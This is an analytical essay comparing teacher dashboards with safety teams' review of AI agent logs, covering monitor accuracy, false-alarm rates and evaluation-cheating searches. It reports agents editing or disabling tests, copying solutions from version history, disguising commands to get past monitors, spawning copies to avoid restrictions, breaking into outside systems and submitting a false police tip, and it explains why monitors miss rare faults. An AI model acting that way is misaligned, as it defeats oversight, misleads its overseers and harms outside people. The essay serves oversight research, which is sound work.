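Log 4 contains the only fault. Its summary is true, since the agent did edit a test file and the remaining tests do pass. The log belongs with the other editing jobs, and the title fits the group. On a test like the one where Clio scored 94%, this pipeline would score 100%.

The safety team sees six logs under "Routine file editing". Somebody who opens two of them at random has a one in three chance of opening log 4. If a group of 600 logs contained one such fault, opening 20 at random would give a one in thirty chance of finding it. Even if log 4 had formed its own group, an ordinary Clio run would have discarded that group as too small.

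Log 4 would be easy to pick out with a rubric item on whether the agent removed or weakened a test, or with a summary required to compare the agent's actions with its instructions. But someone would have to think of including either check.

A real fault produced a very similar result. Some agents on SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, had found the official solution by looking through the project's version history. In *Hodoscope*, Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan (2026) showed one such action to Claude Opus 4.6 and asked whether it was suspicious. The model called it "a routine investigation step", and identified the problem only after it was given a report of the exploit.

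### Finding what nobody listed

Zhong and colleagues address this problem by comparing groups of logs. Their tool, Hodoscope, splits each log into single actions. A model describes each action in two lines, one for what the agent did and one for why, leaving out project-specific details. The tool then maps the descriptions and highlights areas where one model's actions are much more common than those of other models. A person decides whether the difference is harmless.

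In a comparison of models on Commit0, a test in which agents rewrite deleted code, one model, MiniMax-M2.5, kept copying the deleted code from the version history, where it was still available. Nobody had reported this flaw before. After the test's maintainers removed the history, the model's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 points each. The drop is strong evidence that the group on the map corresponded to something real, because the scores don't depend on anyone's reading of the logs.

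The method also saves time. In one set of logs, cheating made up 1.1% of actions. Reading in Hodoscope's suggested order led to a confirmed case after about 4 actions, compared with about 91 in random order. But comparing groups doesn't reveal misbehavior that is equally common in all of them, and a fault that occurs in only a few runs may not form a visible cluster. Hodoscope would probably miss log 4 if it were the only case of its kind.

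Discoveries made this way can be added to a rubric as examples, though with mixed results. Zhong and colleagues added six examples of cheating to the instructions for four model judges. Two older models improved, but a stronger one, GPT-5.4-mini, got worse. At a 5% false alarm rate, it caught 86% of the cheating runs before the change and 58% afterwards.

### Do model judges agree with people?

The usual test of a judge is to have people label the same logs. Raw agreement can mislead, because two readers who hardly ever flag anything will agree on most logs whatever they contain. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa:

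κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Some of the 2026 studies asked concrete questions. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), two researchers and a judge used 50 logs to decide whether one agent had done another a favour and whether it had been asked to. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) gave its judge grading notes for each subgoal, much like an answer key. *iOSWorld* (2026) tested judges on agents that operate a phone.

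Other measures needed more interpretation. For *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts made four judgements, including one about invented values, about teams of agents. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) had one person and one model label the kind of activity in each step. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) looked for coding agents that overstepped their limits.

| Study | What the judge decided | Kappa with people |
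|---|---|---|
| *The Helpful Agent Problem* | Whether and how an agent did a favour | 0.83 to 0.97 |
| *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* | Whether the agent met each subgoal | 0.84 to 0.92 |
| *The Collaboration Tax* | Four judgements about a team of agents | 0.51 to 0.73 |
| *iOSWorld* | Success on phone tasks, judged step by step | 0.51 to 0.61 |
| *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* | Whether a step involved retrieval, planning, reasoning or grounding | 0.43, 0.22, 0.14, 0.11 |
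| *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* | File reading; following instructions; damage to the environment; overuse of resources | 0.85; 0.37; −0.01; −0.02 |

Judges do well when the answer is visible in the log and the criteria are specific. Some of the lower figures are due more to vague categories than to bad judges, since the four experts in *The Collaboration Tax* agreed only moderately with one another on two of the four judgements. The lowest scores for labelling steps come from eight logs and one fairly small model, so they are weak evidence about judges in general.

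The negative kappa values matter most for safety. Suppose a person and a judge each flag one log in 100, but choose different logs. They agree on 98 of the 100, and chance alone would give 98.02% agreement, so kappa is −0.01. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* attributes its negative values to this effect and notes that raw agreement was high. This explanation is correct, but it gives a safety team little reassurance, because when violations are this rare, kappa drops below zero only if the person and the judge agree on almost none of them.

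Missed faults also take a lot of work to count. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) checked some of Docent's flags by hand, for one rubric on each of three sets of agent tasks. Of the flags checked, 87% of 49 were correct on one set, AssistantBench, and all 31 were correct on another, CORE-Bench. The researchers did not estimate how many faults Docent had missed, because the transcripts were too long and complex to make that practical.

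*MALT* (2025) is a dataset of 10,919 agent logs collected by METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. People reviewed 2,690 of the logs for cheating, deliberate underperformance and similar behaviour. The best judges caught 80% to 90% of runs with these behaviours while wrongly flagging 5% of clean runs. They scored 0.96 for detecting cheating and 0.91 for detecting deliberate underperformance, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

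METR warns against reading too much into these scores. The models that deliberately underperformed had been told to, and it was often obvious. Some real cases might leave no trace in the log. A 5% false-alarm rate also becomes a burden when faults are rare. If 20 logs in 1,000 contain a fault, a judge that catches 85% of them produces 17 correct flags and 49 false ones, so only about a quarter of its flags are right.

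Using a second model as a check helps only up to a point. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), a test of whether agents take forbidden shortcuts, two judges from different companies agreed on 93.6% of runs. Human labels, collected mainly for difficult cases, contradicted the judges in 5 of the 23 human-labelled cases where the judges agreed. Models also agree less often on finer labels. When three models labelled the same 523 passages for *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), all three chose the same detailed label for 330, or 63%.

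### The verdict on premise 1

Findings on teacher dashboards may not carry over to agent logs because agents have no fixed list of skills, their tasks often have no known right answer, and the summariser is itself a model that makes mistakes.

The missing list is the least serious of these. A tutoring system's list can have gaps too, as Corbett and colleagues found with the quadratic formula. Open-ended grouping can reveal behaviour that nobody expected, such as the copying on Commit0, so a safety team may be better off than a teacher in this respect.

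The lack of a right answer is a bigger obstacle, though a rubric can partly overcome it. For example, a log often shows whether the agent ran the tests it claims to have run, regardless of what the best solution was. Log summaries mostly lack a check from outside the log. Corbett and colleagues compared mastery estimates with tests that students took without the tutor, whereas most studies of judges compare them with people reading the same text. The corrected Commit0 scores and Docent's reruns are outside checks, but each confirms only one finding and doesn't show that summaries are accurate in general.

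Researchers know that estimates of student mastery tend to be too high, but the errors of model judges have no consistent direction. In *iOSWorld*, the judge that read whole logs was too lenient in 79 of its disagreements with people and too strict in 69, while the step-by-step judge was mainly too lenient. Dubois and colleagues advise validating a scanner again whenever the model behind it changes. However, METR's judges worked across dozens of types of task, while the gaming detectors that Baker and colleagues built did no better than chance on a new lesson.

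The premise therefore holds for common patterns and for concrete questions where people have checked the rubric on similar logs, but not for rare faults or for any assurance that a fault is absent. This is partly because teachers and safety teams need different information. A teacher deciding what to explain again wants the error that half the class is making, which grouping preserves. A safety team may need the one log in 600 where the agent deleted the test. Research on how teachers use class-wide patterns is thus more likely to carry over than research on alerts about individual pupils.

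## Whether teachers use their dashboards

Premise 2 is that whatever makes teachers use a display should also make safety teams use one. To test this, we need to know what using a display involves and what leads people to do it. Researchers know most about whether the teacher opened the page, which is the easiest part to measure.

### Four stages of use

Suppose a teacher sets ten fraction problems on ASSISTments, an online mathematics platform, and most pupils have to see the answer to problem 6. The platform's report colours those pupils' answers red. It colours an answer green if the pupil got it right first time without hints, and orange if the pupil got it right eventually, with hints.

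To use a dashboard report, a teacher has to open it, understand it, decide what to do and then act, and may stop at any of these four stages. The teacher may never open the report, or may misread it, for instance by concluding that the class can't divide fractions when the problem was badly worded. A teacher who reads it correctly may decide that the problem can wait, or may plan to go over it and run out of lesson time.

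Most research divides dashboard use into similar stages. *Primary School Teacher Perspectives on Effective Dashboard Use in the Classroom* (van Kessel, Molenaar and colleagues, 2025) describes three: awareness that the data are there, interpretation, and enactment, which means acting on that interpretation. In this model, a decision to do nothing is also a response, which is a good reason to separate deciding from acting. One teacher in the study said that choosing not to act was "something I've really had to learn".

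Holstein and colleagues saw such a decision while testing Lumilo, their smart glasses for teachers. The glasses showed a teacher that a normally diligent pupil had done nothing in the tutoring system for over five minutes. The teacher went over, found the pupil playing video games, and asked how the pupil was feeling. The pupil had just been through a break-up, so the teacher allowed a day off from maths. The tutoring system's log would show an alert followed by no work, as it would if the teacher had ignored the alert.

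### How often teachers look

The most detailed figures on how often teachers open reports come from ASSISTments. Between July 2023 and June 2024, 2,351 teachers set 121,890 assignments on the platform and opened the report for 65,877 of them (54.0%).

On average, 62.7% of pupils completed an assignment when the teacher opened its report, compared with 31.1% when the teacher did not. We can't conclude from these figures that opening reports helps pupils finish. Conscientious teachers may both read reports and get their pupils to finish, and a teacher who knows that hardly anyone has started an assignment has little reason to open its report.

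Figures from other platforms vary widely. *Teacher dashboards in practice* found that in observed mathematics lessons where pupils worked on tablets, teachers consulted the dashboard 8.3 times per lesson on average, though this varied greatly between teachers. After checking it, they mostly gave individual feedback or extra instruction.

Zearn Math, a platform that about a quarter of US elementary pupils use, is at the other extreme. In *A national megastudy shows that email nudges to elementary school teachers boost...*, Duckworth, Ko and colleagues (2025) report that 140,461 teachers logged in to its dashboard an average of 3.62 times between 1 August and 14 September 2021. The standard deviation was 8.49, more than twice the average, so a minority of frequent users must have pulled the average up. The period began before term in many schools, so the figure probably understates normal use.

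The platforms differ in what they require of a teacher. Pupils can use Zearn without their teacher ever logging in, whereas a teacher carrying a live display around the classroom can check it at a glance. Counting how often teachers open a dashboard also doesn't measure the three later stages.

### A trial that randomised the invitation

To test whether looking at a report changes anything, researchers working with ASSISTments randomised an invitation to look. They could not make half the teachers look and stop the other half, because teachers on a public platform decide for themselves whether to look.

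From late August to early December 2024, the platform randomly assigned teachers at login to see a message about the report or no message. The message popped up when a teacher created an assignment, described the report's benefits and urged the teacher to look at it. The main analysis covers 330 teachers who were new to the platform and set at least two assignments. Of the 174 in the message group, 75.3% opened the report on their first assignment, compared with 62.8% of the 156 who saw no message.

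One short message therefore got about one extra teacher in eight to open the report. In every 100 teachers, about 63 would open it without a message and about 25 would not open it even with one, so the message changes what only the other 12 or 13 do. Chance decided who received the message, so the teachers who got it should otherwise be like those who didn't. Any difference between the two groups' pupils should therefore come from the 12 or 13 teachers who opened the report because of the message, which makes it possible to estimate how opening it affected pupils.

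This method, called a randomised encouragement design, depends on two assumptions that the data can't confirm. The message must affect pupils only by getting the teacher to open the report, and it must not deter any teacher who would otherwise have opened it.

In the average class, 41% of pupils completed the second assignment when the teacher had seen no message, and 49% did when the teacher was in the message group. If an extra 12.5 teachers in 100 produced this whole 8-point gap, the effect in their own classes must have been 8 ÷ 0.125, or 64 percentage points. The researchers estimated the effect on five outcomes this way.

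| Outcome on the second assignment | What counts equally | Estimated effect of viewing the first report | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils started it | Each teacher | +51 points | −19 to +224 | 0.12 |
| Pupils started it | Each pupil | +10 points | −13 to +33 | 0.38 |
| Pupils completed it | Each teacher | +64 points | +2 to +268 | 0.04 |
| Pupils completed it | Each pupil | +4 points | −21 to +28 | 0.72 |
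| Performance compared with earlier pupils on the same problems | Each pupil | +0.03 | −0.14 to +0.18 | 0.73 |

Only one of the five results is statistically significant, and its interval runs up to 268 points, although a completion rate cannot rise by more than 100. The interval is so wide because the message had only a modest effect on viewing, which makes it what statisticians call a weak instrument. The message raised viewing by 12.5 points, with a margin of error of about 10 points either way. The estimate comes from dividing 8 points by that rise, which gives 36 points if viewing rose by 22.5 points and 320 if it rose by 2.5. The researchers call an effect of around 60 points unrealistically high. They rely on a test that remains valid with a weak instrument, but it supports only the claim that the effect is above zero.

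Even that claim rests on weak evidence, a single p-value of 0.04. If there were no real effects, five independent tests would have a 23% chance of producing at least one p-value below 0.05. The chance is somewhat lower here because the tests overlap.

The result also disappears when each pupil counts equally. The teacher-level analysis gives a teacher with ten pupils as much influence as one with a hundred, and the apparent benefit was concentrated among teachers with few pupils. Among teachers with fewer than 22 pupils, viewing was 48% without the message and 63% with it, and completion was 29% without it and 45% with it. Among those with more than 43, viewing hardly differed (75% and 77%), but completion was 54% without the message and 49% with it. Such a small difference in viewing is unlikely to have caused the five-point drop in completion, so the drop is probably due to chance. This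 suggests that chance could also easily produce an eight-point gap in the whole sample.

The researchers then repeated the analysis without the third of teachers who had the most pupils. The estimated effects on completion became large and significant, at 82 points in the teacher-level analysis and 64 in the pupil-level analysis. There was a reason to exclude this group, since comparing teachers with and without a message reveals little when nearly all of them behave the same way in either case. But the researchers had not planned this analysis, and removing the group whose completion rates went the other way was bound to raise the estimate. The pupil-level interval, from 44 to 86 points, is probably also too narrow, because the platform randomised teachers but the analysis allowed only for similarities between pupils in the same class.

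The trial is good evidence that a prompt gets new users to open a report once, but weak evidence that opening it led more pupils to finish their next assignment. It found no sign that pupils did better on that assignment, although one look at one report would be unlikely to produce a measurable gain so soon.

### Emails to 140,000 teachers

A much larger experiment casts doubt on the assumption that a prompt works only by getting teachers to use the report. In autumn 2021 Duckworth and colleagues randomly assigned Zearn's teachers to one of 15 sets of weekly emails, or to a plain reminder that opening emails earned them raffle tickets. The emails ran for four weeks, and the main outcome was how many lessons pupils completed.

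The most effective emails urged teachers to log in each week for an updated report on their pupils. Over the four weeks, these teachers' pupils completed an average of 0.09 more lessons than the comparison group, which averaged 1.78. This was a rise of 5.06%, which the researchers reduced to 3.30% because the best of 15 results is usually partly due to luck. But in their main analyses, they found no significant change in how often teachers logged in.

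Duckworth and colleagues point out that pupils can use Zearn without their teacher logging in, so the email may have worked simply by reminding teachers to give Zearn some lesson time. The ASSISTments message might have had a similar effect by making new users take the platform more seriously. That effect was probably small, since it was a single message with no data about pupils. But even a small effect would matter, because the method attributes the whole gap to the few teachers whom the message persuaded to look, which multiplies any direct effect by eight.

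Emails that included or linked to data about the teacher's own pupils did 2.26% better than those that did not, though the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. One set of emails that used such data, urging teachers to log in and check which pupils were struggling, produced no gain. An alert about struggling pupils may be useful during a lesson but much less so in an inbox. The tracking software recorded only about a quarter of the study's emails as opened.

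The emails led to an average of 0.03 extra lessons, fewer than almost everyone had expected. Before seeing the results, the scientists who had helped to design the emails predicted an average of 1.07, a sample of teachers predicted 2.90, and Zearn's staff predicted 3.87.

### What teachers asked for

A common explanation for disappointing dashboards is that they don't meet teachers' needs. Holstein and colleagues tried to avoid this by asking teachers what they needed before designing anything. They first asked five middle-school maths teachers what superpowers they would like to have in class. The teachers wrote their ideas on cards, ranked them, and could then add cards from teachers who had taken part earlier.

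All five teachers wanted to see pupils' thought processes and to know who was truly stuck and who was almost there and needed only a nudge. Most ranked seeing thought processes above nearly everything else, including misconceptions. "Knowing whether students really know something", the card closest to a mastery estimate, ranked below most other common ideas. The teachers valued a chain of reasoning because they could act on it. If they saw a pupil take a wrong turn between one line of an equation and the next, they could step in at that line.

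In interviews, ten teachers, including those five, asked for the "why" as well as the "what". A count of a pupil's errors is of little use if the teacher can't tell whether the pupil is careless and needs motivating, or confused and needs teaching. The teachers also complained that earlier reports mostly contained what they already knew, and they wanted notifications only when something conflicted with their expectations.

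One classroom incident shows why such surprises are useful. Lumilo flagged a pupil for possible hint abuse, which the teacher thought was out of character. The pupil turned out to be colour-blind and could not tell the tutoring software's green for right from its red for wrong. The glasses had detected the behaviour but not its cause. The alert was useful because the teacher knew the pupil well enough to doubt it and went to look.

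Teachers did not always accept the features they had asked for once they saw them. Four of the five had wanted to know which pupils were making careless errors. When the researchers showed three teachers a mock-up that labelled pupils this way, all three were strongly uncomfortable with a computer judging a pupil's motivation.

Teachers were also divided over advice on how to spend their time. They had asked for help setting priorities, so the researchers showed five of them a storyboard of a system that nudged them to move on from one pupil to another. The five consistently rejected it. One said "I don't need that", explaining that an educator knows when other children need attention. They welcomed a display that showed who might need help and left the choice to them. But in later sessions with a working prototype, teachers consistently asked for explicit recommendations, such as a question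 to open a conversation with a struggling pupil.

These reactions may be compatible. Other researchers interviewed ten teachers and ran an experiment with 35 on "mirroring" dashboards, which only display information, and "advising" dashboards, which also help interpret it. They found that the better type depended on the classroom situation, including the teacher's time pressure. A teacher may welcome advice when several students want help at once, even if the same advice would seem insulting at a quieter time.

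More information can also make deciding harder. When the prototype showed many pupils struggling with different topics at once, teachers became anxious about how few they could help. They asked for adjustable alert thresholds, so that a chaotic class would produce fewer alerts. Like the teachers Aleven and colleagues consulted, they also wanted to see the raw work behind each judgement.

All this comes from small groups of teachers, nearly all of whom had used adaptive software before. Their preferences are better evidence of what they would be willing to use than of what would help their pupils. The teacher who objected to the nudge was confident that educators know when to move on. In an earlier study of seven classes, four teachers said they tried to give most of their time to pupils they expected to struggle, but the researchers found no significant link between how much time pupils received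 and their test scores.

### Trying a tool on a recorded class

A mock-up can't show how often an alert will be wrong, and a faulty prototype could disrupt a real lesson. Holstein and colleagues therefore developed an intermediate method called Replay Enactments.

They used the tutor's log of a real 40-minute lesson to recreate the class in a computer lab, with an invented name at each empty seat. Each screen replayed one pupil's work at its original speed. The software was the real system, running on the recorded data. The teacher walked round the room in the glasses, saw symbols appear above the empty chairs, and said aloud which pupils they would help and what they would say. One teacher remarked halfway through, "I'm acting like [the students are] really here now".

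The first five teachers often looked at a pupil's screen and disagreed with the symbol above the chair. The researchers adjusted the detectors between sessions, and sometimes during them. At first, the "struggling" symbol appeared when a pupil's recent errors passed a threshold. The researchers extended it to pupils who avoided hints and pupils who had used hints properly but were still stuck, and made it glow brighter the longer a pupil stayed stuck. By the last two sessions, these disagreements were fairly rare, but the teachers and lessons also differed between sessions, so this is only rough evidence that the detectors had improved.

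Because the lesson is already over, nothing the teacher does can change the recorded pupils' results, so researchers can test whether a tool draws attention to the pupils who would have learned least without help. In six further sessions with a fixed design, teachers could not see the pupils' starting or later scores, but they spent significantly more time near the seats of pupils who had started with lower scores and of those who went on to score worse than their starting scores would predict.

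The researchers call this preliminary evidence. They compared the results with those of the four teachers in the earlier study, who had real pupils competing for their attention and whose movements observers recorded by hand. The sessions also had no pupils in the chairs, so they could test where teachers went but not whether their help worked. In a later classroom experiment, pupils learned more when their teachers wore the glasses.

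The method should suit agent logs well. A safety team that tests a summary tool on old runs with known faults can also record which runs the analysts open. The main weakness of the classroom version would matter less, because an analyst who reviews a finished run can't influence it.

### What daily users say they need

Van Kessel and colleagues interviewed 26 teachers from nine Dutch primary schools who used dashboards every day, and coded 865 remarks from their answers. Of these, 300 concerned data literacy, the ability to turn data into a decision. Another 223 concerned knowledge of teaching and of the pupils, 214 concerned conditions in the software or school, and 128 concerned other skills, such as general computer use.

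When discussing data literacy, the teachers talked most about finding and using the data (112 remarks), then about interpreting it (87) and turning it into a decision (63). They said much less about checking afterwards whether the decision had worked (20) or framing a question before looking (18). van Kessel and colleagues suggest that people may talk more about what they find difficult, so a higher count does not mean that a skill is more important. Earlier research they cite found that teachers can often read a graph of pupils' progress but struggle to interpret and act on it.

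Remarks about teaching knowledge were most often about knowing the individual pupil (57), because this gives the data meaning. One teacher explained that it was easier to interpret a class's figures knowing that the class works very quickly.

Among the outside conditions, teachers most often mentioned how the software structures its lessons (38 remarks), followed by whether the school had a clear idea of what the dashboard was for (31), their freedom to depart from the software's plan (26) and working on the data with colleagues (25). Technical faults also came up often (23). Teachers mentioned extra training and more time 16 times each, and money only 3 times.

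These interviews show more about how teachers use dashboards than about what leads them to do so. The researchers recruited volunteers through professional networks, and all of them already used a dashboard every day. Because the researchers interviewed no teachers who had given up on dashboards, the interviews can't show whether the users had more skill, time or support. Teachers may also use dashboards differently in class from how they describe in an interview.

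A large survey of teachers partly fills this gap. Teachers used digital data more when they had positive beliefs about technology, were competent with such data and had the necessary tools. Collaboration between colleagues and support from the principal were linked to use indirectly, through the teachers' own characteristics. The survey covered digital data in general rather than dashboards specifically. Competence may also result from use as well as lead to it.

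Personal background seems to matter less. *How Teacher Characteristics Relate to How Teachers Use Dashboards* (2021) examined why dashboard use differed so much between teachers in two case studies. Age, gender, motivation and teaching experience were not directly related to use.

A teacher who acts after looking at a dashboard may not be acting because of it. Knoop-van Campen and Molenaar distinguish feedback that a dashboard prompts from feedback that teachers initiate themselves or give in answer to a pupil's question. Only feedback prompted by the dashboard is evidence of its use, and an observer often has to ask the teacher what prompted the feedback.

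### Conditions for uptake

Premise 2 is a causal claim, but randomised experiments support only the first two of the seven conditions below. The evidence for the other five comes from comparisons between teachers or from what teachers said they wanted.

| Condition | Stage it mainly affects | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt inside the software, when the reader has just created work to check | Opening | Moderate. It raised viewing by 12.5 points in a randomised trial, but only for new users and one report. Weekly emails on another platform did not measurably raise log-ins. |
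| Information about the reader's own class | Deciding and acting | Weak to moderate. Emails with such data did slightly better in a very large experiment, which measured pupils' lessons and not what teachers did with the data. |
| More pupils than the reader can easily follow | Opening | Weak. Without a prompt, 75% of ASSISTments teachers with more than 43 pupils opened the first report, compared with 48% of those with fewer than 22. |
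| Skill in interpreting data | Understanding and deciding | Weak to moderate. A large survey and the Dutch interviews agree, but neither shows which is the cause. |
| Reasons, surprises and the raw work behind each judgement | Understanding | Weak to moderate. Teachers asked for these in several rounds of design work, but no experiment varied them separately. |
| Control over alerts and over the final decision | Deciding | Weak. Small design studies support it, and teachers' wish for advice varied with the situation. |
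| Time, working software and a shared purpose in the school | All four | Weak. The evidence is mostly interviews with teachers who were already daily users. |

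## Whether safety teams use what agent logs show

A teacher can ignore a dashboard for a whole term and still teach the class. Some people on safety teams can't ignore alerts about agent logs, because answering them is their job. Others use log summaries much as teachers use dashboards, when they have time and expect to learn something. Premise 2 could hold for only one of these uses.

### Queues and browsing

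In queue reading, software flags individual runs and lists them for someone who is responsible for reviewing them. Each alert stays open until that person decides what to do about it. In browsing, an analyst looks around in a tool such as Clio or Docent, with or without a question in mind, and no backlog builds up if the analyst doesn't open it for a month.

When an analyst is assigned to review alerts, the alerts usually get opened, which is the first of the four stages of use. Teachers on ASSISTments left 46% of their reports unopened, but an analyst who did the same with a queue of alerts would soon have to explain the backlog. The analyst can still fail at the later stages by misreading an alert, wrongly dismissing it or not getting the fault fixed. Someone who only browses the logs can fail at any of the four stages, including opening them.

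People often combine the two modes. Someone does an optional search of old logs for a particular fault, and people then check the results one by one, as they would a queue.

### OpenAI's internal coding agents

In March 2026 OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents its staff use. A language model, at that time GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the full record of each run, including the agent's tool calls and reasoning. The monitoring covered 99.9% of internal coding traffic, and most of the rest came from unusual or local set-ups. The system sends the more serious cases for human review within 30 minutes.

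Over five months the monitor checked tens of millions of runs and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity. That is about seven a day, or at most one per 20,000 runs if "tens of millions" means at least 20 million. A few people could carefully read seven logs a day, even long ones. The misbehaviour OpenAI found included agents disguising commands to get past monitors, calling other copies of themselves to avoid restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet. OpenAI had found no real cases of sabotage or scheming.

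The queue is manageable, and reviewers read it far more regularly than teachers use dashboards. But the 30 minutes measure how soon a case reaches a reviewer, not how well the reviewer judges it. A short queue could also mean either that agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor fails to flag cases it should. OpenAI's monitor flagged everything that employees had independently reported, as well as other cases. That is somewhat reassuring, but employees report only what they notice, so the comparison can't reveal faults that both they and the monitor missed.

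### Why rare faults fill a queue with false alarms

The usefulness of an alert depends heavily on how common the problem is. The figures below are invented, and they favour the agent detector.

| | Pupils in one class | Agent runs |
|---|---|---|
| Number watched | 30 | 10,000,000 |
| Number with a real problem | 6 stuck pupils | 100 serious faults |
| Share of real problems flagged | 80% | 99% |
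| Share of the rest wrongly flagged | 10% | 0.1% |
| Correct alerts | 4.8 | 99 |
| False alerts | 2.4 | about 10,000 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | about two in three | about one in a hundred |

The agent detector misses far fewer problems than the teacher's dashboard and raises false alarms a hundredth as often, yet almost all its alerts are wrong. Its false alarms also take longer to check. The teacher can walk over to a pupil's desk and see within half a minute that nothing is wrong, whereas an analyst who spent five minutes on each alert would need about 840 hours, or 21 working weeks, to check them all. For two alerts in three to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless run in 200,000.

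Having a second model check the first one's alerts can help a lot. Suppose it keeps 99% of the correct alerts and dismisses 99% of the false ones. About 98 correct and 100 false alerts remain, which a person can read in two days. But this assumes that the second model rarely misjudges the runs that the first one misjudged. If it dismisses only half of the false alerts, about 5,000 of them remain, and only one alert in fifty is correct.

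Real faults can be much rarer than one in 100,000. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for cases where Claude had broken into real outside systems during testing. A simple first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, narrowed these to 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

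Reading each of the 9.2 million transcripts for one minute would take a person about 77 working years. At this scale, people can read only the transcripts that remain after several rounds of software filtering, so they never see a fault that the first scan misses. A teacher with a faulty detector can still observe the pupil directly.

### Correct alerts that reviewers dismissed

Assigning someone to a queue doesn't guarantee good decisions. Anthropic found this with the environments it uses for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by having it practise tasks for rewards. An environment is a task together with its scoring, and if the scoring has a loophole, the model can learn to cheat.

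Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes an automated system that reviews environments before and during training, and people judge the ones it flags. By spring 2026, the company was producing environments faster than the system could review them, and flaws were appearing faster than staff could fix them. In April, the company froze changes to its production environments for about a month. During the freeze, it flagged more than 10% of them for problems such as loopholes and broken tasks, and restored each one only after fixing it.

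In some cases, human reviewers opened the monitors' alerts but wrongly dismissed them as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The reviewers may have been short of time, tired of false alarms or unsure what counted as a flaw. Rarity probably doesn't explain their mistakes, since a problem that affects one environment in ten is closer in frequency to the classroom example than to the agent one. Anthropic is now tightening the criteria for dismissing an alert and expects to work with the environments' owners to make the monitors more precise.

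These reviews covered training tasks rather than individual agent runs, but they are close to a safety team's work because a person had to decide whether a software finding about a model's behaviour was correct.

### Hospital alarms and security desks

All this suggests an objection to using classrooms as a model. A safety team's queue is much more like the alarms on a hospital ward or at a company's security desk than like a teacher's tablet. A ward monitor sounds when a patient's heart rate crosses a limit, and a security alert appears when network traffic fits a suspicious pattern. In both places staff must respond, real emergencies are a small share of the alarms, and the well-known danger is alert fatigue, in which people who have answered many false alarms start to answer slowly or not at all. Teachers also know their pupils, which is how one of them came to doubt the hint-abuse alert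 about a colour-blind pupil, whereas an analyst usually knows nothing about a flagged run before opening it.

The objection is largely right about queues. A safety team that wants to know how many alerts a person can handle, or how to set a threshold, should look to evidence from hospitals and security desks before evidence from schools. Anthropic's dismissed flags suggest a similar problem, though they don't establish that fatigue caused the dismissals.

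A hospital alarm sounds when a measurement crosses a threshold, whereas an alert about an agent is usually a model's interpretation of a long text. The reader has to judge that interpretation, much as a teacher has to judge a dashboard symbol for "unproductive struggle", so the teachers' demand to see the raw work behind the symbol is relevant here. Alarm research also mostly concerns what happens after an alarm sounds. Most agent logs never set off an alarm, so somebody has to choose to read them, which is much closer to a teacher choosing to check a dashboard than to someone responding to an alarm.

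### How CAISI searched its old evaluations

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the federal standards agency NIST, tests how capable AI agents are. In 2025 it built a tool that uses language models to search logs from CAISI's past evaluations for cheating. People then checked every case of successful cheating that the tool reported.

Successful cheating was rare on most of the tests. On Cybench, a set of 40 hacking exercises, GPT-5 solved three by finding the answer or a walkthrough online, and an older OpenAI model, o3, solved one that way. On 498 software-repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the code that already contained the fix. Another model, o4-mini, passed five tasks with changes that would not have worked as real repairs. In one, it disabled a failing check instead of fixing the cause of the failure.

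CVE-Bench requires an agent to attack a server through a specific known flaw. GPT-4o instead sent random data until the server stopped responding, and the automatic scoring accepted this. In CAISI's 15 tasks, several models found ways around the intended flaw. Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried to guess the answer to at least one Cybench exercise, and none succeeded.

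Unlike most browsing, this search went through all four stages. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* lists the changes that followed. Coding evaluations now run offline, and agents in cybersecurity evaluations can only install software packages and visit approved sites. CAISI also found problems with some of its own instructions. It had never told models not to look up Cybench answers, and its CVE-Bench rules forbade "any additional information" about a flaw, although CAISI thought downloading the source code was reasonable. The new rules allow agents to inspect the code, forbid them to look up attacks, and require them to use the named flaw. With clearer rules, the review tool also raised fewer false alarms.

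This was easier than a teacher's task, partly because the people who read the logs worked for the organisation that wrote the instructions and configured the test machines, so they could fix a problem once they understood it. They were also searching a limited archive, so they could start with an "overzealous" tool and refine it later. A team can tolerate many false alarms during a few weeks of development, but they would be a serious burden in a permanent queue.

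CAISI also designed the output for its human readers. The tool listed the message numbers where a reviewer could check each claim, combined the verdicts of several models, and had information about the intended solution.

CAISI staff made one useful discovery without the tool, by reading transcripts that other evaluators had published. The others ran SWE-bench Verified without internet access, while CAISI allowed it. The test's documentation had no clear instruction on this.

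The UK AI Security Institute analysed 6,390 transcripts from its own safety tests for problems such as refusals and faulty tool use. It published the work to encourage other evaluators to review their own transcripts, so such reviews may still be the exception.

### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic model, was generating example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out. One page was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips from the public. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), Claude filled in a form saying it might have information about one of the murders. The police did not know until Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later. They then found the tip, which nobody had forwarded to them, labelled as spam in the website's records.

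The tip system held one record of the event, which looked like any other worthless message. Only the agent log could show that an AI model had sent the message and why. The run was part of Anthropic's own evaluations or internal use, so presumably only the company's staff could have read the log.

*Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) describes the review that uncovered most such cases. It began in July with cybersecurity tests in which internet access was supposed to be off. Staff later extended it to all runs in which Claude could have reached the internet, including those where it was meant to. They looked first for incidents as severe as the known break-ins and then for lesser ones, so an invented tip on a web form would have come late. This order was defensible, but a member of the public or a detective could have been dealing with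 the consequences for weeks before anyone at Anthropic looked.

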